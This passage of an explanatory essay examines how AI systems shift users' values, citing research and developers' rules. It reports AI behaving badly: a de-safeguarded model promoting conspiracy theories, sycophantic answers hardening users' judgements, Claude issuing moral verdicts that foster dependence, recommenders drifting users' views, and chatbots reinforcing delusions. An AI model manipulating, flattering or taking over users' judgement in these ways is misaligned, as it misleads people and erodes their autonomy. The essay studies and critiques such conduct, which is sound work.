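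The formula measures how far the person is from the baseline path at each step, not how far they have moved since the last step. Someone could therefore jump to the cap in one step without breaking the rule. A lasting change also uses up more of the budget every week, even after the person has stopped changing.

The formula also compares averages. If a policy were equally likely to make someone much more left-wing or much more right-wing, their expected position might not change, and the measured influence would then be zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect the influence, because it compares the probabilities of the different paths.

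### A sudden improvement and a slow decline

Suppose that in the first week of 1965 an assistant tells the gay man about Evelyn Hooker's research, and he soon stops wishing to be straight. On an invented scale, his values move 40 points that week and stay there. Bob's recommender moves his values one point a week for 40 weeks, and then they stay there too. Neither man's values would have changed without the system he used.

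| Over 52 weeks | Gay man | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Largest move in one week | 40 | 1 |
| Distance from the baseline at the end | 40 | 40 |
| Sum of the weekly distances | 2,080 | 1,300 |

A speed limit of five points a week would stop the man's self-acceptance and allow Bob's decline. Any limit on the final distance would treat the two men alike. The budget in the formula does worst, since it penalises a good change for coming early and lasting. If B were 1,500, the man's change would exceed it and Bob's would not, because the man changed earlier and spent more of the year away from the baseline.

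An experiment on conspiracy theories shows that the problem isn't confined to invented numbers. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had them discuss it with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. In their first study, which had 1,092 participants and used a model whose safeguards had been removed, belief rose by an average of 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant.

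A cap on average change wouldn't distinguish between these two effects, even though nearly all the theories were false. A cap on large individual changes would mostly block the better effect, since 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. User ratings wouldn't have corrected the mistake either, because participants thought the model that promoted conspiracy theories was more collaborative and had stronger arguments.

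The participants started out unsure, and the experiment measured beliefs, not values. Even so, it suggests that the size of a change is poor evidence of its quality. Limits on size may still be a worthwhile precaution when nobody knows whether a system's influence is good, since smaller mistakes are usually easier to undo. But they reduce all influence, including the kind people want.

### The other four conditions

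Epistemic integrity requires that the system not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This would stop Bob's recommender if his theories are false, even if it moved him slowly. Some evidence suggests that such a rule can work. When Costello and colleagues told a standard model to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to argue against them stayed roughly the same, at 11 points.

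The remaining 4.6 points show why accuracy isn't enough. A few of the model's claims were still false, but a system can also mislead people by choosing which true claims to mention. Kanwal and Tran apply the condition only to factual errors, not moral disagreements, so it would not correct someone who comes to despise poor people without believing anything false about them.

Reflective endorsement requires the person to be reasonably satisfied with the whole course of events when they look back from the end. It has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob's later self would be satisfied. Kanwal and Tran mention that a designer could require endorsement over a longer period, but this gives no protection if the system influences Bob throughout.

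Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences. For example, someone may work long hours to support a family and end up neglecting it. The system could encourage that person to change the goal so that it serves the deeper commitment again. But people often go through such conflict when they grow. Daniel had to keep listening to music that bored him, and a patient who begins to want to recover from anorexia may be more torn than she was before. By contrast, a fanatic who has given up everything that competed with the cause may have almost no inner conflict.

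The last condition, empowerment under uncertainty, applies when the system isn't sure what the person wants. The system should then favour policies that keep the person's options open, including the option to revise their beliefs and values. This requirement resembles the ability to change course in the procedural test. It counts against Elsa's cult and against a feed that teaches Bob to distrust everyone who might correct him. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for it, and a designer would still have to decide which options matter. Parenthood, for example, closes off many options, but few people would want an assistant to discourage it for that reason alone.

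A policy has to meet all five conditions, so Bob's approval alone can't justify changing him. This makes the proposal harder to game than any single objective in the table. It also makes the proposal more likely to block growth, because a policy that would help someone has to meet every condition too, and adding a condition can only reduce the number of policies the system may use.

### Choosing and measuring the baseline

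Both proposals depend on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. For a recommender system, doing nothing has no obvious meaning, since a feed has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default because a feed ranked by users' votes might show it, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. An AI tutor could then change a pupil's interests about as much as a good teacher would. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people are already heading towards addiction, discrimination or violence. An assistant that warned the medicated gambler about his drug would move him away from that baseline, so helping him would use up some of its budget.

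Using a human as the baseline can be worse. If the baseline for the gay man in 1965 were a typical therapist of the time, it would include steady pressure to become straight. An assistant that only listened to him would then appear to have influenced him a great deal. The result may depend on a comparison that the theory can't justify, as with Boorse's choice of a reference class.

Researchers can sometimes measure influence well once someone has chosen a baseline. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed made people use the platform more and made their political opinions more conservative.

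Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect. Gauthier and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that people kept following the conservative activist accounts they had begun to follow. In the simplified example, Bob returns to his natural state as soon as the system does nothing. Real users may not, so a company can't just turn its system off to find out what they would have been like without it.

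The experiment also supports treating preferences as layered. According to the University of St.Gallen, the algorithm strongly affected opinions on current issues but had no effect on which party people said they supported. A developer who measured influence with a single number would have to decide how much weight to give a shift in opinion relative to a shift in political identity. Kanwal and Tran's proposed formula leaves that choice open.

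Some influence appears only with repeated use. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day study, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day. Their preference for whom to talk to about personal matters shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. In two shorter experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human. Those who talked to the AI became more willing to choose one again, even if they had asked for a human.

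These results could help a developer set a limit, but they don't show whether the change is good. One person may have had nobody to talk to and found real support, while another may be withdrawing from friends. The measured shift could be the same in both cases, as it is for Bob and Diana.

The choice of comparison group can also hide gradual changes. In *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on personalised language models, several effects on users grew by about the same amount in every group from one session to the next. Users felt closer to the model over time and told it more about themselves, though the experiment doesn't show that either caused the other. If a developer used one of these groups as the baseline for another, the measured influence on such outcomes would be close to zero.

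*Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that most methods for training and evaluating language models still assume that users' preferences are fixed, although people's goals can change considerably over months of use. Comparing users with people who don't use AI would avoid some of these problems, but this is getting harder to do. Surveys cited in *Tailored to you* found that about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults use AI every day. People who don't use AI may differ from users in age, work and outlook, and their own values may be changing as the people around them use it.

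## What deployed AI systems do, and the rules they follow

Developers of chat assistants can't wait for researchers to agree on a baseline, because people already ask these systems whether to forgive a brother, leave a husband or give up a religion. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have published rules for how their models should behave in such conversations. The European Union has banned some kinds of manipulation by AI since February 2025. Each of these sets of rules implies a view of what counts as damaging a person's values or judgement, though none mentions value corruption.

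### Handing moral judgement to Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions looked for such damage in ordinary use. They define a distorted value judgement as one that isn't true to the person's own values. For example, someone may care about a forest and know that it matters ecologically, but an assistant may pressure them, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above it. Pressure in the opposite direction would count too. The researchers don't say which should rank higher, because they think each person has to discover their own values.

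A transcript rarely shows a user's own values, so the researchers measured how far users relied on Claude for moral judgements. They call this the potential for distortion. They rated each conversation on a four-level scale, and Anthropic's summary of the study gives the rates for the three levels above "none".

| Level | What happens in the conversation | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on values but keeps the final say | About 1 in 70 |
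| Moderate | The user regularly asks for verdicts, such as whether they are a good person | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | About 1 in 2,100 |

The sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code, and a more capable one rated the rest. In a validation test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's. That is a lenient standard, since a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Severe cases are rare, at about 0.048% of conversations, but at that rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 of them.

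In the moderate and severe cases, users mostly asked about people they knew, such as whether a partner was manipulative, or whether they had behaved badly themselves. Claude often gave a firm verdict instead of helping them work out what they thought, and they seldom objected. Claude wasn't promoting an agenda, and Anthropic points out that people gave up their judgement voluntarily. A test based on self-determination is hard to apply to such cases, because the user directs the conversation and can stop at any time.

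The scale measures dependence more than corruption. If a woman whose husband hits her keeps asking whether this is abuse, a plain yes may be the most useful answer, but it would still count towards a moderate rating. If a man reasons his own way into despising poor people and uses Claude only to check his grammar, the rating would be "none". The researchers also excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because an assistant shouldn't empower such people. That is sensible, but it means they applied a moral standard before they rated any conversations.

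In the December sample, the researchers found no case in which a user's value judgement had demonstrably become distorted. This is weak evidence that it never happened, because they could recognise distortion only if the user expressed regret or something similar in the same conversation. They did find distorted actions in about 0.018% of conversations. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say it hadn't sounded like them.

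Studies by outside researchers give a less worrying picture of typical use. Anthropic (2026) let three research groups analyse its usage data without seeing any conversations. A Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, such as legal or financial questions, in over half of about 250,000 conversations. But people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and they usually adapted Claude's text instead of using it word for word.

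All these studies rely on Claude to describe the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the tool's descriptions of groups of conversations sometimes "assume the worst", partly because its prompts favour clear descriptions of harm. The disempowerment study used the same tool under its earlier name, but the study's rates are probably less affected than its vivid summaries because Claude could answer "none" on the rating scale.

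### Approval before and after regret

The disempowerment researchers also analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that a value judgement or an action had actually become distorted. The method partly explains this lower share, because expressions of regret were among the main signs of distortion, and people who regret a conversation seldom rate it well.

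Users who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still gave more thumbs up than average. Bob would be in this group. A developer could not tell from his approval whether his beliefs were true, and he would have no regret to report.

Training Claude directly on these ratings could reward it for taking over people's judgement. In practice, developers often train a preference model to predict which responses people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward. The researchers tested one of these models on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt Claude into disempowering the user. They generated 32 responses to each and had the preference model choose the best from increasingly large sets. The share of disempowering responses barely changed as the sets grew. So this preference model did not strongly reward the behaviour, even though the raw ratings might have suggested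 it would, but it did little to discourage the behaviour either.

Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not determine why. New models may have contributed, people may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, and different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Separating effects from associations

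None of these studies of conversation logs can show that Claude changed anyone's values. For example, the Oxford group in Anthropic's programme found that users were more positive when Claude was warmer, but cheerful users may draw warmer replies. Experiments that assign people to different assistants provide better evidence about causes.

Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two such experiments with a total of 1,604 participants for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). People who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right, and less willing to repair the relationship, than people who received less flattering ones. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more. This shows that flattery affects judgement, but the researchers measured what people intended to do just afterwards,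 not whether they came to care less about their friends.

Evidence on attachment is more mixed. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues published an earlier analysis of the 28-day trial that found a shift towards confiding in AI. People assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended ones, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The researchers assigned the topics at random, so the topics probably caused these differences. People who spent more time with the chatbot were also lonelier and more dependent, but they chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led them to use it more.

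Causes are hardest to identify in research on delusions. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Jared Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Such histories can show how a user and a chatbot build on each other's claims. But because these people were selected for reporting harm, their histories can't show how common such cases are, or whether they would have become ill anyway.

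OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. Many of them may have been ill before they started using ChatGPT, but the assistant still has to respond to them.

### Two developers' rules

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their rules in long documents. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls its Model Spec a formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI last revised the Model Spec in August 2026.

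The table treats the main rules as if they were tests of value change, and includes the European ban for comparison.

| Rule | Test it mostly relies on | What an assistant can observe | Error it risks most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: users may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection | Endorsement, with harm as a check | Stated wishes and patterns of requests | Passing corruption |
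| Anthropic: Claude may influence people only by legitimate means | Process | Its own messages | Passing corruption from other sources |
| OpenAI: models should respect real-world ties | Harm and process | What the user says about other people | Blocking growth when those ties are bad |
| OpenAI: models should not reinforce delusions or mania | Dysfunction | Strange claims, reported sleep, sudden changes | Blocking growth that looks strange |
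| EU: no manipulation that distorts behaviour and causes significant harm | Process and harm | Its own techniques, but rarely the harm | Passing corruption |

**Reliance.** Askell and colleagues consider it acceptable for someone to rely on Claude for code they don't want to learn to write. Claude should respond differently if the person has said they want to improve their own skills, or if it can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

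Applied to values, this rule would let someone consult Claude on every moral question if they would approve of doing so after thinking it over. But Claude has to predict that approval, which its earlier answers may already have influenced. The clause about the person's interest offers some protection, although it requires Claude to judge what is good for them. Askell and colleagues want Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom that flattery, manipulation, fostering isolation and "enabling unhealthy patterns" are corrosive, and that paternalism and moralising are disrespectful. Most of these are safe to condemn, but "unhealthy patterns" is riskier because, according to much of the accumulated wisdom of 1965, the phrase would have applied to the life of a contented gay man.

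Anthropic leaves the balance between wellbeing and autonomy largely to Claude's judgement, because a narrow rule can teach a model something broader than its developers intended. If Claude were trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, it might learn to put protecting itself ahead of the person's interests. Anthropic accepts that judgement is harder to predict and evaluate than a rule. The DSM-5 field trials showed how much trained clinicians can disagree even with written criteria, so Anthropic would need to test whether Claude reaches the same conclusion when users describe the same situation in different words.

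Laukkonen and colleagues describe another danger in asking a system to support people's flourishing. The system may contain hidden assumptions about the good life, steer everyone towards a few approved values, and present this as kindness. They conclude that users and communities should authorise the system's aims, not that it should satisfy every preference.

**Manipulation.** Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should treat that as a sign that something is wrong. This is the easiest of the rules for an assistant to apply, since the evidence is in its own messages. The assistant doesn't need to judge whether the user's new value is good. But following the rule doesn't stop others,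 such as a cult, from manipulating the same user.

In the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI pledges not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. The pledge covers what other people do with the models as well as how the models talk to users. A single conversation may not reveal misuse, because a request for ten versions of a moving speech looks much the same whether it comes from a charity or a cult recruiter.

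OpenAI added the section on real-world ties in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, with examples about closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. Users and companies building on the model cannot override the section.

The rule would be useful to someone whose only confidant is a chatbot, but its value depends on which relationships the assistant encourages. An assistant that kept sending the gay man back to a family and a church that condemned him would have helped preserve his wish to be straight. It could also have followed the rule by helping him find other gay men to talk to. Having nobody left to talk to is therefore a better sign of corruption than losing touch with particular people.

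**Signs of illness.** The same revision extended OpenAI's guidance on self-harm to signs of delusions and mania. The assistant should acknowledge how a user feels without reinforcing baseless beliefs. This is a modest use of the dysfunction test, because the assistant only has to withhold agreement, not diagnose anyone. If it misreads an unusual but healthy person, it usually does little harm.

It is harder to decide which beliefs have no basis. Claims that neighbours have hidden transmitters in the walls are easy to doubt, but many religious people sincerely believe that God has called them to a task. Clinicians can ask what is normal in a patient's community, but an assistant may not know which community the user belongs to. The Soviet psychiatrists who thought Petro Grigorenko's political ideas were symptoms would also have said they were declining to reinforce a delusion.

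In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises in general. That guidance may help Bob more than the guidance on delusions, since his theories are false but he isn't ill.

OpenAI has separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, the assistant should intervene early when there are credible signs of danger and encourage the teenager to involve parents or other trusted adults. Extra caution makes sense for people whose values are still forming, and the option of other trusted adults matters for teenagers who are in danger from their parents.

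### The European ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if two conditions are met. First, the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. Second, this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

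Like Wakefield's definition of disorder, the EU ban requires both that something has gone wrong and that it does harm. Wakefield's definition requires a mechanism inside the person to fail, whereas the ban requires a technique to distort a person's decision, so it can also protect healthy people. Without the harm condition, the ban could cover a shopping assistant that uses a false countdown to sell a slightly more expensive shampoo. If harm alone were enough, it could cover a chatbot that poses as a human friend and leaves a user deeply distressed when she learns the truth, even if it never affected her decisions.

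It still might not protect Bob. A recommender system that ranks other people's videos by predicted clicks may not count as using a purposefully manipulative technique. His outlook could also change for months before he made any decision that a regulator could point to.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, found this second gap in the European Parliament's draft, and the final law still refers only to behaviour. They argue that preferences and behaviour influence each other, so a system that learns what people like and adapts to it will also change what they like. Suppose an assistant spends January teaching a woman to distrust banks, and in December she withdraws her savings and loses them. By then, nobody may connect her decision to the assistant's influence. They propose closing the gap by also banning systems that purposefully and materially distort people's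 preferences.

The proposal defines preferences broadly, as any conscious or unconscious process that gives rise to liking or disliking, so it would cover most changes in values. But "distort" is harder to apply to preferences than to behaviour. For behaviour, the legal test is whether the person would otherwise have made the same decision. That test is not enough for preferences, because they change all the time for good reasons. Daniel, for example, would not have loved jazz without his weeks of listening. A regulator would have to distinguish distorting a preference from developing it.

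Franklin and colleagues offer some help with this. They call a system manipulative if it gains from changing someone, acts as if it were planning to do so, and does it covertly. A regulator could investigate all three without deciding which preferences are healthy. They admit that covertness is only a rough guide, since a person can recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it. They also say that an informed decision requires people to understand how the AI is influencing them. The Hong Kong experiment suggests that few users could meet that standard in a long conversation.

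The case for extending the ban is strong for systems that gain from changing people and hide what they are doing. If lawmakers kept the requirement of significant harm, regulators could act once harm was likely, without waiting for a bad decision. Without that requirement, the ban could cover a language tutor that quietly makes lessons more fun so that pupils come to enjoy them. A cap on the amount of influence could also rule out such a tutor.

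### Seven weeks of growing devotion

Suppose Nadia, a 27-year-old accountant, watches a documentary about industrial fishing and asks an assistant whether its claims are true. She stops eating fish in the second week, joins a campaign group in the third, and soon spends four evenings a week with it. In the fifth week she quarrels with her father, who works in a cannery, and in the sixth she starts giving the group a tenth of her salary. In the seventh she asks the assistant to help her write a resignation letter so that she can campaign full-time.

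Nothing in this account justifies concern about her values. Intensity, speed, family quarrels, sacrifices people can afford and unpopular opinions are common when people grow. Getting annoyed when questioned isn't a symptom either. Before she sends the letter, the assistant can still ask how long her savings will last, as it would if she were leaving to open a bakery.

Other details would justify raising a concern:

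- She sleeps three hours a night without feeling tired, her thoughts race and she is spending wildly, or the change began soon after she started a new medicine.
- The group's leader keeps her bank card, reads her messages or forbids her to see her sister.
- She says that she wants to do less for the group but is afraid to, or finds that she can't stop.
- She is resigning because of a factual claim that is false, such as that the oceans will be empty by next summer.
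- She has started asking the assistant for permission to doubt the cause, or for a verdict on each friend who disagrees with her.

None of these depends on whether the assistant favors the cause. A developer could check this by giving the assistant the same history, but with Nadia campaigning for the fishing industry, and seeing whether it raises the same concerns.

The ordinary signs are weak evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that of 1,000 users whose devotion grows as fast as Nadia's, 20 have come under a controlling group. Family quarrels occur in 12 of those 20 cases and in 294 of the other 980. An assistant that raised a concern after every quarrel would do so 306 times and be right in 12 of them, or about 4%. Suppose instead that it waits until a user mentions that someone controls her money or contacts, which happens in 8 of the 20 cases and 5 of the other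 980. It would then be right 8 times out of 13, or about 62%, but it would miss the other 12 users in controlling groups.

The way the assistant raises a concern can reduce the harm done if the concern is mistaken. It shouldn't tell Nadia that she has been brainwashed or that this isn't the real her. If the leader has her bank card, the assistant can say it is worried about that, explain why, and ask whether she could get the card back if she wanted to. If she is barely sleeping, it can ask about her health and suggest that she see a doctor soon, while still taking her views on fishing seriously. If she is in immediate danger, her safety comes before any discussion of her values.

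The assistant should also examine how it contributed to the change. If it gave her thirty arguments against industrial fishing and two in favour, it should give her the arguments in favour that it left out. It should also correct any false claims it made. It can do both without deciding whether her devotion is growth, and it would have had the same duty if she had become indifferent to fish.

To notice most of this, the assistant needs to remember earlier conversations, because if it sees only the seventh week, it sees only a resignation letter. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. But tracking Nadia for seven weeks would create a record that someone could use against her. A safer default might be for the assistant to log its own arguments, ask Nadia about the rest, and let her see and delete whatever it keeps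 about her.
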